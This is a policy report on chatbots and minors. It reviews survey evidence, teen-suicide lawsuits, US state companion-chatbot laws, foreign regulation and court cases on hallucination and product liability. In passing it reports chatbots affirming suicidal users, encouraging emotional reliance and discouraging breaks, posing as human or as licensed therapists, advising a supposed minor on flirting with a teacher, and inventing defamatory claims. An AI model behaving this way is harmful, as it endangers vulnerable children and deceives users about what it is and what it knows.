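Many young people report that chatbots help them. In a survey by Myers and colleagues, 65% of adolescents believed that AI had helped them or a friend, and 9% reported harmful experiences. Including friends raises the first figure, because several respondents could be reporting the same person's experience. Among the Australian children who had used these tools, 85% said a tool had made them feel something positive, such as happy, smart or reassured, and 47% had felt something negative, so at least 32% had felt both. Neither survey shows that anyone's life improved, and some children may have felt smart because they had finished a maths assignment.

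Relief is the best-supported benefit but also the easiest to misread, because a girl who writes to a chatbot at her lowest point of the week will probably feel better the next morning whatever she does. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era*, a study with the company Surgo Health, found that short-term relief was common but didn't consistently lead to good experiences over time. Young people who used AI in place of care were more likely to have neutral or negative experiences than those who used it alongside other support. The way they used AI may not explain this difference, since people who have only a chatbot to turn to are likely to be worse off already.

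Practising conversation with AI is common, especially among children who find it hard to make friends. In Common Sense Media's survey, 47% of AI users who had a hard time making friends had practised conversations or social skills with AI, compared with 37% of those who didn't find it hard at all. *What Parents Can See* (2026), which compares parents' and teenagers' posts on Reddit, classifies benefits because most existing schemes cover only risks. Neither source measured whether practice made later conversations easier. Because a chatbot never gets bored or changes the subject, it may help children practise starting a conversation but prepare them poorly for talking with other children at school. Among the vocational college students, those who felt supported by chatbots became more socially anxious, whereas one would expect them to become less anxious if practice helped much.

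The case that chatbots help is strongest for young people who would otherwise have no help. Four in ten American teenagers who had a major depressive episode in the past year report receiving no mental health services, according to AJMC (2026). In the survey by Surgo Health and the Jed Foundation, 12% of people aged 13 to 24 had used generative AI for their mental health, and 65% reported turning to it because they had no one they trusted to confide in. For these users, a chatbot should be compared with no help, not only with a therapist. The surveys don't include a comparison with no help, and a chatbot could still do harm if it gave bad advice or made someone stop looking for a person to help.

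Among children who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39% told Common Sense Media that a chatbot had given them information about where to find mental health support. The share was 48% among those who felt lonely at least sometimes. Some of the others may have discussed only minor annoyances, so the share needn't be 100%, but it should probably be above half for lonely children.

*Designing Around Stigma* (2026), a study on menstrual health, shows how access can depend on the product. One workshop participant asked My AI instead of searching the web because her mobile data package covered only social apps. Others found its answers shorter and more direct than Google's. Another participant avoided using it for health questions. When she had asked it about a headache, it told her to "sleep again".

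### What deaths and lawsuits can establish

Several families have gone to court over the deaths of teenagers who had long conversations with chatbots. These cases are the most serious evidence of harm, but they can't establish how often it happens. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many similar young people used the same chatbot and lived. The number of such deaths is also uncertain, because parents may never discover a conversation on a locked phone, and a case with a detailed transcript is far more likely to reach a lawyer.

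Many teenagers who die by suicide will also have used a chatbot by coincidence. Suicide is the second leading cause of death among Americans aged 5 to 24, according to AJMC, and Pew found that 64% of teenagers had used a chatbot. Even if chatbots had no effect on suicide, about 64 of every 100 teenagers who died by suicide would have used one, and probably more, since troubled teenagers are more likely to seek support from AI. To detect an effect, researchers would have to compare the chat histories of teenagers who died by or attempted suicide with those of similar teenagers who did not. The chatbot companies hold most of the records needed.

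The messages from a single case can still show what a chatbot told a suicidal boy, in what order, and whether its safeguards worked. In Adam Raine's case, court filings described hundreds of flags that led to no action, and a company should fix that failure even if it didn't contribute to a death. The transcripts in the publicised cases tend to be intimate and highly affirming, according to Kim, Xie and Yang, and the chatbot sometimes agreed with the user's negative thoughts. That makes a harmful effect plausible, but the transcripts don't show what would have happened without the chatbot, and suicide usually has more than one cause.

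Legal complaints need particular care because only one side writes them. A family's lawyers choose which messages to quote, and the company may not answer in detail for years. Any court ruling on one death would determine legal responsibility for it, but would not establish how much risk other children face.

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper for an American think tank, treats child suicides as a clear reason to regulate but advises lawmakers to reject the "addiction" narrative. These positions are compatible because lawmakers can require a chatbot to handle suicidal conversations properly without knowing how many users are dependent on it.

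Surveys give an approximate rate for less severe harms. In Common Sense Media's survey, 17% of chatbot users reported that a chatbot had said or shown them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age, and only a third of those told a trusted adult. Herbert and colleagues found that 20% of Australian users had experienced a potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction. Harmful advice was reported by 6% of users. The largest category, at 13%, was a chatbot "attempting to control them in some way", which could describe anything from a threat to a repeated reminder to study.

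### How little of this concerns licensed models

Few of these studies look separately at chatbots built on another company's model. Researchers mostly ask about AI in general or about ChatGPT, which OpenAI both trains and operates. Teenagers can report using My AI, but they can't be expected to know which company's model it runs on.

Snapchat's My AI has a large young audience, at least in Britain. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) cites a survey of 1,000 children in which 31% had used it, compared with 32% for Gemini and 43% for ChatGPT. In the United States, only 2% named any social media chatbot, a category that includes My AI, as the AI they used most, according to Common Sense Media. Both results may be accurate. My AI comes with an app teenagers already have, so many will try it once, but those who want a long answer to a school question will use ChatGPT.

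A product's share of homework questions is a poor measure of how much minors rely on it emotionally. A lonely boy might use ChatGPT for essays every day and confide in Snap's My AI only late at night, and a survey that records only his most-used tool would miss this. Researchers would need to ask minors which chatbot they confide in, then compare users of different products. With families' permission, Snap could use its own records to help.

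## What the law requires of chatbot operators

Lawmakers began writing rules for these products before most of this research existed. New York passed a law on AI companions in 2025, and California followed that October with the first such law to include protections specifically for minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025).

### California's first law

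California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over several interactions. An operator is anyone who makes a platform with such a chatbot available to a user in California.

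The definition leaves out bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. It also leaves out video game characters that can talk only about the game and can't discuss subjects such as self-harm, and voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir up emotions.

An operator owes every user three things:

- a clear notice that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled
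- a notice that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors"
- a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service

If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that they are talking to AI, whether or not anyone would be misled. It must remind them at least every three hours of continuing conversation that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

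These duties are narrow. In Utah's tests, My AI allegedly advised a supposed 15-year-old on how to flirt with her Spanish teacher. SB 243 might well permit this, since the chatbot produced no image and didn't tell her to have sex. The three-hour reminder will also reach few children. British children in the Vodafone poll averaged 42 minutes a day with AI. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, also points out that SB 243 doesn't specify how long a pause must be to restart the clock, so a girl who chats for fifty minutes at a time, before school, at lunch, after dinner and in bed, might never see a reminder.

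From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The number will be hard to interpret, because a high count could mean many distressed users, good detection or an oversensitive filter. Operators must also use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but the law doesn't define that term.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages and $1,000 per violation. The minimum matters because the harm from a missing notice is hard to measure in dollars.

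### Whether a general assistant counts as a companion

In California, Snap would have a weak argument that My AI is a general assistant inside a social app and not a companion, because the state's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on what the company built it for. My AI can suggest a recipe, but it can also comfort a girl whose friend has stopped speaking to her. Its friendly persona weakens the argument further. The exclusion for productivity tools applies only to bots used for nothing else.

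The most contestable question is whether My AI can sustain a relationship across conversations. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) read the definition as covering a general-purpose chatbot if it can recall past interactions and meet social needs when a user prompts it to. The best evidence would therefore be Snap's records of how much earlier conversation it sends back to the model, and tests of how My AI answers someone who wants company. An operator that deleted each conversation when the user closed the app would have a better defence, but it might still lose because the statute never mentions memory.

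Oregon's definition is harder to meet than California's. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering the user, keeping up a dialogue on personal matters, and asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and a system must do all three. My AI asked a supposed eight-year-old an unprompted question about what she liked to do for fun, but that is hardly an emotional topic. Snap could reasonably argue that My AI falls outside Oregon's definition even if it meets California's.

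It could not make that argument under New York's newest law. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language, with exceptions for customer service, workplace tools and a few other narrow uses. The definition includes My AI, ChatGPT and probably most tutoring apps.

### Adam's Law

On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which replaces part of SB 243 and is named after Adam Raine. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), applies mainly to operators that let children use their chatbots.

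From July 2027, these operators have to set four defaults for anyone under 18, and only a parent can change them:

- no memory of earlier conversations, with some allowance for users of 16 and over
- no push notifications
- no more than one hour in a single session
- no more than two hours a day on all of the operator's companion chatbots

Unlike ordinary parental controls, the defaults stay in place even if no parent links an account. The two-hour cap wouldn't affect a child with average use, but it would stop a fourteen-year-old from talking to a companion from 9 p.m. to 1 a.m., unless he switched to another company's app. The evidence for switching off memory is weaker, since memory had almost no effect on attachment in the four-week trial with adults.

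Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen kinds of chatbot behaviour. These include claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion, simulating romantic interest, praising a child out of proportion, discouraging breaks and encouraging "reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support". In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me". A prosecutor could argue that this reply discourages breaks or encourages emotional reliance.

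When an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, California's statute requires it to either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. It has to try to notify a parent only if it learns that a child has died or seriously harmed herself because of the conversations, and it must then also keep the relevant records for at least three years. This gives operators more choice than Lecher (2026) describes in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, which reports that they will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

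The advertising rules would require Snap to stop using Californian children's chats to refine its interest categories for advertisers. An operator may show a child an advertisement based on what she asks to buy in that session, but it may not use that information to profile her. Snap might also find it hard to justify sending a child's question and IP address to outside advertising partners, because operators may share her information only for limited purposes.

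Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. An operator that negligently left push notifications on for 10,000 children could face a penalty of up to $50 million. Children can also sue, but they don't get the fixed minimum damages that SB 243 provides. They must show actual harm, and emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress.

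The change from SB 243 to Adam's Law seems to leave a gap in protections for minors. Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder, but most of the replacements start six months later. As the text reads, an operator in March 2027 will have to determine users' ages but will owe a 13-year-old little more under these two laws than it owes an adult. Few operators are likely to remove the reminder for six months, but the deletion would also suspend the rule on sexual content.

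### Twelve states, at least fourteen laws

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws as of 1 September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, while those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. California and New York have each passed a second law since that count, bringing the total to at least fourteen laws, still in twelve states as far as published counts show.

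Other counts differ because they measure different things. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reported twelve states in June, before Hawaii's governor had signed, but names only eleven. Maine and Utah have more general laws on telling people they are talking to AI. Tobey and colleagues also found at least eight state laws that deal only with mental health chatbots. Many more bills are pending or have failed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 bills introduced in 37 states this year.

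All twelve states require operators to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a crisis protocol. They differ on most other points.

| Law | AI-identity notice | Limits on manipulative design | When the rules for minors apply | Enforcement | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | If a reasonable person would be misled; every three hours for minors until the end of 2026 | None | The operator knows the user's age | Injured users, at least $1,000 per violation | January 2026 |
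| California, Adam's Law | Periodic, in language a child understands | Fourteen behaviours, plus limits on time and memory | The operator checks ages or treats everyone as a child | Prosecutors, up to $15,000 per child; harmed children | January 2027, mostly July |
| New York, Article 47 | At the start and every three hours, for everyone | None | No separate rules | Attorney general | November 2025 |
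| New York, Article 48 | No reminder of its own, but the chatbot may not pose as human | Twelve "unsafe" features | Unless the operator has established that the user is an adult | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation | January 2027 |
| Washington | At the start and every three hours; hourly for minors | Techniques that prolong an emotional relationship | The operator knows, or the chatbot is directed to minors | Consumer protection law, with damages that a court may triple | January 2027 |
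| Oregon | If a person would think it human; every three hours for minors | Manipulative engagement | The operator knows or has reason to believe | Injured users, $1,000 per violation | January 2027 |
| Colorado | Every three hours, for everyone | Manipulation and emotional dependence | The operator must estimate ages | The attorney general has proposed detailed rules | 2027 |

Idaho's and Nebraska's laws, which start on 1 July 2027, require reminders every three hours for minors, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Connecticut requires reminders at the same intervals as Washington. New York's Article 47 limits the opening notice to once a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025).

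Oregon's law sets fixed damages of $1,000. Gluck's comparison lists fixed damages under Washington's law, but Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) finds none, and the House's version of the Washington bill contains none.

Washington has gone further than most in describing manipulation. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the version that the House passed, lists eight techniques. One is simulating loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end the conversation. Inspectors can measure this, as De Freitas and colleagues did by saying goodbye to companion apps and counting the manipulative replies. "Excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment", also on the list, would be much harder to count.

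The differences in the age rules also have large practical effects. Under California's current rule, an operator can avoid the duties towards minors by not learning users' ages. Oregon's "reason to believe" standard limits this option, because a user who writes about her seventh-grade teacher has given the operator reason to believe she is a minor. New York's Article 48 removes it almost completely. Operators must treat a user as a possible minor until an accepted method shows otherwise, and they may rely on a stated age only if it is under 18.

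### Why the duties fall on the operator

California's laws bind whoever makes the chatbot available to users. Snap does that for My AI, while OpenAI supplies a model to Snap. OpenAI has these duties for ChatGPT because it offers ChatGPT to the public. News reports often blur the distinction between offering a chatbot and supplying its model. Lecher writes that "creators of chatbots" could be liable, and Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, refers to a "chatbot developer".

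Oregon's and Washington's definitions also include companies that control a chatbot or access to it, which Gluck thinks may widen them slightly. "Access" most naturally means users' access to the chatbot, which the operator controls, but a plaintiff might argue that a supplier also controls access because it can cut off the operator's API account. New York's Article 48 extends to an operator's affiliates and owners, but an independent supplier is neither.

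The law makes operators responsible for behaviour they can only partly control. Under Adam's Law, for example, Snap must take reasonable measures to stop My AI from claiming to have feelings, although it can't retrain the model. Orrick warns that companies that license a chatbot may have "limited visibility and control" over its capabilities, and advises them to renegotiate who bears the liability.

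The supplier's timetable for retiring models could also create a legal problem for the operator. From July 2027, an operator must complete a risk assessment before it releases a "substantially modified" chatbot. Substantial modifications include any update that materially changes how the chatbot works or performs, so replacing the underlying model would often qualify. If a supplier retires a model at short notice, the operator may have to rush the assessment of the new one or temporarily switch the chatbot off. To prepare for this, an operator could negotiate a longer notice period and access to the supplier's child-safety tests.

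Larger operators must also pay for an independent audit. For existing products, the first is due by 1 January 2029, with another usually required every two years after that. The full report stays confidential, but the operator must publish a summary. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032, so a small maker of talking toys would probably not need an audit before then, though it would still have the other duties.

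New York's Article 48 voids contracts in which someone takes on an operator's liability in exchange for using its products. This seems aimed at terms of service that make users bear the loss. It probably wouldn't stop Snap from negotiating for OpenAI to cover some of Snap's costs.

### "This is AI" and "this may be wrong"

None of the state laws compared here requires a general warning that a chatbot's answers may be false. For example, a chatbot that reminds a boy every hour that it isn't human would fully satisfy Washington's notice rule, even if it also told him to take twice the safe dose of ibuprofen.

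An operator can't rely on an accuracy warning to meet its duty to identify the chatbot, because a line like "ChatGPT can make mistakes" doesn't tell anyone that ChatGPT isn't a person. California's notice that companion chatbots may not suit some minors is closer to a warning, but it doesn't tell parents about hallucination. An operator could remove every accuracy warning from its app without breaking the notice rules in these laws, though general consumer law would still forbid it to mislead people about the chatbot's reliability.

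Some provisions deal with false answers indirectly. Adam's Law requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from diagnosing or treating a child, whether the advice is right or wrong, unless the product is a regulated medical device. It also requires operators to assess the risk of foreseeable physical harm. Colorado limits claims that a chatbot is a health care provider, dietitian or lawyer, which should reduce misplaced trust. But a chatbot presented without such credentials can still give an adult the wrong dose, and the companion laws leave any warning about such errors to the operator.

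There is a case for requiring an identity notice rather than an accuracy warning. A legislature can specify an identity notice in one sentence, and a screenshot is enough to check compliance. Generic accuracy warnings have done little in experiments, so requiring one might reassure operators about their legal risk but barely help users. Better evidence supports requiring working source links in health answers, but none of these laws requires them.

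### Europe, Britain and Australia

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives the model supplier duties of its own. Under the Act, the "provider" of an AI system is the company that puts it on the market under its own name, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system in its work. Snap is therefore the provider of My AI, even though OpenAI or Google is the provider of the model inside it.

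Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required chatbot providers to design their chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. As in the American states, this disclosure duty does not cover the accuracy of the chatbot's answers.

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required suppliers of foundation models to give companies that build on them documentation of the models' capabilities and limitations. The European Commission gained the power to fine suppliers a year later, and suppliers of models released before the rules began have until August 2027 to comply. Open-source models are largely exempt from this duty unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Snap can therefore demand information about a model's weaknesses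 that no American law on companion chatbots entitles it to, but it need not pass this information on to its European users, including teenagers.

Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age in a way that distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. A regulator would find it difficult to prove such exploitation by a chatbot that is merely affectionate. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. The delay doesn't affect the chatbot notice, and most consumer chatbots are not classed as high-risk.

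Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 mainly regulates services that let people see other users' posts or search the web. A one-to-one chatbot that does neither can fall outside the Act. The government announced in February 2026 that it would close this gap for illegal content. Until it does, data protection law, which the British regulator used against Snap, may be more useful.

Australia has gone further on companion chatbots. Industry codes that apply from March 2026 require them to keep sexual content and material that encourages self-harm away from minors, which in practice means checking users' ages. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million. In October 2025, the regulator, eSafety, used its legal powers to make four companion chatbot companies explain how they protect children.

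### Congress, the FTC and the attorneys general

The United States has no federal law specific to companion chatbots. The GUARD Act, introduced in Congress in late 2025, would require disclosures and ban AI companions for minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Orrick describes another bill, the CHATBOT Act, as part of a federal effort to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. Neither bill appears to have become law. Levy reports that Congress is doing little to regulate AI, while President Trump has warned states not to regulate it either.

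In September 2025, the FTC ordered Snap, Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI and xAI to provide information, including about their disclosures and how they make money from engagement. Snap stands out on that list because it is known for offering a chatbot built on other companies' models. If the FTC publishes the answers, they could fill a large gap in the public evidence.

In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general warned the leading AI companies in a joint letter that they would hold the companies responsible for harm to children. Around forty signed another letter that December about chatbots' flattering and delusional replies, and asked for independent safety audits. The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, separately told OpenAI he had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's effects on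 young people. A letter can't impose a legal duty, but it makes it hard for a company to claim later that it didn't know of the problem.

### How far the law should go

Children's advocates want operators to have a duty of care, which would oblige them to prevent foreseeable harm and not only to post notices. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger" and blamed pressure from the technology industry. He praised New York's Article 48 as the strongest such law in the country. *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet from his organisation, supports the New York bill and notes that the state's attorney general helped write the bill.

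The hardest question is how reliable a chatbot has to be before a company may offer it to children. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, *AB 1064* (2025), which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it because he thought it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban". Connecticut has since adopted a similar standard.

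Newsom's worry has a technical basis. A language model assigns some probability to almost any sentence, so nearly every chatbot is literally capable of a harmful reply. At the 0.01% rate of rule-breaking replies that Snap reported for My AI, a company can foresee with near certainty that some replies will be bad, even if it has done everything reasonable to prevent them. Supporters of the stricter standard can answer that toymakers can't sell a toy that injures only one child in 10,000, and that a company unable to meet the standard can still sell to adults. Adam's Law takes a middle position by requiring the operator to look for the risks, take reasonable measures against them and let an auditor check. That seems the better rule for a technology whose errors nobody can eliminate, provided the audits are good.

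People also disagree about age verification. The Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) argues that the bill pushes companies towards checking everyone's age, because its duties begin once an operator "knows" a user is a minor and it doesn't make clear what counts as knowing. Adults may not want to upload identification before discussing something private, such as a divorce. *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from the Business Council, a New York employers' group, objects that an earlier version of the New York bill required age checks while defining a minor as someone the operator actually knows to be one.

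New York's law partly addresses the privacy objection. Operators must offer more than one method of checking age, including one that needs no government identification or lets the user stay anonymous, and must delete the data afterwards, with narrow exceptions. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, notes that companies have little time to build this before January.

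California lets operators skip age checks if they give every user the child's protections. An operator that doesn't know a user's age can't lift those protections, so a 45-year-old would lose the chatbot's memory and be cut off after an hour. Most general-purpose products will surely check ages instead. The check may be easy for apps, because California will require phone operating systems to pass on the user's age bracket, as Eichen and Leong explain. But that bracket is based on the age someone enters when setting up the device, so a child with a parent's old phone may still pass for an adult.

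The law's effect on general-purpose products such as ChatGPT is also disputed. The Business Council complained that New York's bill would "sweep in educational, research, and general-purpose tools" and effectively ban minors from using them. The objection has some merit against the final text too. Article 48 prohibits a chatbot from implying a "professional relationship" with a minor, giving its "personal opinions", or using personal matters that a minor mentioned in an earlier session. A maths tutoring chatbot might break all three rules by writing "as your tutor, I think you're ready for fractions now, since you struggled last week". Gluck told Levy that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

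Business groups have already won narrower legislation. Before the legislature passed AB 1064 in 2025, senators limited the bill to companion chatbots, removing kinds of products that had "raised opposition concerns." An early draft of SB 243 required outside audits, but that requirement was later removed. These records show that opposition preceded the changes, but not which companies asked for them. The industry isn't united. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill that became Adam's Law, according to a committee analysis for the California Legislature, while OpenAI supported the final law.

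Fully exempting general-purpose chatbots would be a much bigger mistake than regulating homework tools and romantic companions identically. Companies are right that these products differ, and identical rules will produce some silly results. But Adam Raine was using ChatGPT, a general-purpose product, and so are most American teenagers who turn to a chatbot for comfort, if they confide in the same products they use for everything else. Lawmakers could exempt tutors that discuss only schoolwork, as Washington has done for narrow educational tools, and regulate any chatbot that will provide companionship to a lonely child.

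## Whether warnings protect companies in court, and whether suppliers are liable

Most of the new statutes have barely begun to apply, so courts have decided chatbot cases mainly under older defamation, negligence, product liability and consumer protection law. A warning can matter under each of these, but for different reasons.

### Two false answers, two results

Journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, he got a summary that falsely linked radio host Mark Walters to embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

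A false statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader could take it as fact, and OpenAI's warnings helped it most on this point. Riehl had seen the company's notices about errors and knew from experience that ChatGPT gave made-up answers. According to AEI, an American think tank, ChatGPT had also replied that it could not open the link he gave it and had no information from the period of the lawsuit. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and found within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Cason concluded that a reader in his position would not have believed the accusation without checking.

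The warnings also helped OpenAI on the question of fault. Walters' lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people, the ABA Journal reported. Cason answered that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes, since under that rule no amount of care would be enough. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. OpenAI's expert said the company led the industry in its efforts to reduce errors and warn users, and Walters called no expert to dispute this. He also conceded that he had suffered no actual loss.

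Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, considers the case too weak to offer much guidance. He notes that if standard disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, there is no point in bringing one. The ruling probably doesn't go that far. Riehl was close to an ideal reader for OpenAI because he distrusted the answer and knew how to check it. Someone who had never caught ChatGPT in an error would be more like the people in the experiments on warnings, many of whom kept accepting wrong answers. Walters had no say in the warnings, which protected OpenAI only because of their effect on Riehl.

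Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers on 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that said customers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt believed the chatbot, bought two tickets and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused the request.

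Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the small-claims body in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission". A chatbot is part of the company's website, he reasoned, and the company is responsible for everything on it. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. (The fares and taxes he lists imply C$670.88, so two slips in addition cost Moffatt C$20.)

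The two results are compatible because both depended on whether it was reasonable to believe the chatbot. Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the airline's site less reliable than another, whereas Riehl had several reasons to doubt ChatGPT.

Moffatt's case is a limited precedent, though. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and Rivers did not discuss an accuracy warning. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so a company that did might do better. And the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may have used much simpler technology than today's.

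Still, Rivers' reasoning would be a problem for an operator that hopes to rely on a disclaimer under the chat box. Air Canada's wrong answer had included a link to the correct rule, which is more useful than a general reminder to check. Rivers said the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

### Newer rulings on false statements

A German court has gone further than Rivers. In January 2026, Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, described a Munich publishing house as known for dubious business practices. Google's software had confused the publisher with other companies. On 28 May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, treated the summaries as Google's own content and held Google directly responsible. It barred Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for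 each breach.

A German court rejected Google's argument that users could check the results for themselves, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). Techdirt notes that an invented claim is hard to check when it appears in none of the linked sources. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that a disclaimer telling users to verify the information did not protect Google either.

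Google has said it will appeal, and the judgment is only a temporary injunction. German law makes it easier to win an order to stop a false statement than to win damages, because the claimant does not have to prove that the company was careless. Four days later, a Berlin court took a different view in a dispute over trademarks and unfair competition. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a commentary by a German law firm, explains that the Berlin judges thought users saw such summaries as a digest of other people's websites. That argument would be weaker for a chatbot like My AI when it answers in its own persona and shows no sources.

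The next American test of disclaimers may be *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a lawsuit that the conservative activist Robby Starbuck filed in October 2025. He lists 22 false statements by Google's AI tools, including invented criminal convictions and accusations of sexual assault. In July 2026, Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case.

Google cited Walters' loss and argued that its warnings ruled out reasonable belief and malice. Adams replied that Cason had decided after both sides had gathered evidence, while he had no record of which disclaimer Google had shown to whom. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement, so a careful reader like Riehl would help Google less there.

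Starbuck says he told Google about the problem repeatedly, including in two letters to its legal department before the first of the 22 statements. If he can prove this, Google will need a stronger defense than a general notice, because knowing about a particular falsehood is different from knowing only that a model makes mistakes. Other parts of his case look much weaker. His figure of 2,843,917 people who saw falsehoods about him comes from Google's AI, as does the alleged admission that Google designed it to harm people like him. A model that makes up criminal records could easily make up both of these claims. Adams accepted them only because a Delaware judge at this stage must decide whether claims are possible rather than likely.

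### Why an error warning may not answer a claim about design

In all of these cases, the harm came from a false statement. But when a family sues over a child's relationship with a chatbot, the chatbot's factual errors may hardly matter.

| Claim | What the plaintiff usually has to show | What an accuracy warning can do for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | Readers could take a damaging falsehood as fact, and the company was at fault | Give readers a reason to doubt it, and serve as evidence of care |
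| Negligent misrepresentation | A user reasonably relied on a careless false statement and lost by it | Make reliance less reasonable |
| Failure to warn | A proper warning would have prevented the injury | Help only if it covers the danger that caused the injury |
| Defective design | An unreasonably dangerous design caused the injury | Little, if a safer design was available |
| Deceptive practice | The company's claims or omissions were likely to mislead | Little, if the deception concerns something other than accuracy |

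Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after ten months of using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. She alleges that he had fallen in love with one of the characters. Most of the messages in her complaint express affection and make no factual claim that he could have checked.

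In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed nearly all the claims to go forward. At that stage she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the app caused Sewell's death. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas the characters expressed.

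American product law generally expects a company to fix a danger, not just warn about it, if a reasonable design change would remove it. For example, an operator could stop a character from claiming to be human. A notice under the chat box saying that the character makes mistakes would be a poor excuse for not doing so, particularly if the user is 13 and wants to believe the character is human.

Under Florida law, someone who didn't read a product's warning can't blame the injury on its wording, which helps companies whose users tap past pop-ups. But in her failure-to-warn claim, Garcia says that she herself would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger. Conway let the claim proceed without requiring Garcia to show that she usually heeded warnings. If other courts accept Garcia's argument, operators will have to consider what warnings parents see, since parents may never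 open the app.

Conway also allowed the deceptive practices claim to proceed. Garcia alleges that characters insisted they were real people and that some presented themselves as licensed therapists. If an app displays "AI can make mistakes" above a character that calls itself a psychologist, a teenager could take this to mean that the character is sometimes wrong, like any psychologist.

The companies' broadest defence was that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. Judge Conway was "not prepared" to accept this so early in the case, so the companies could raise it again with more evidence. A higher court could well disagree, and winning on this point would protect companies far better than any disclaimer.

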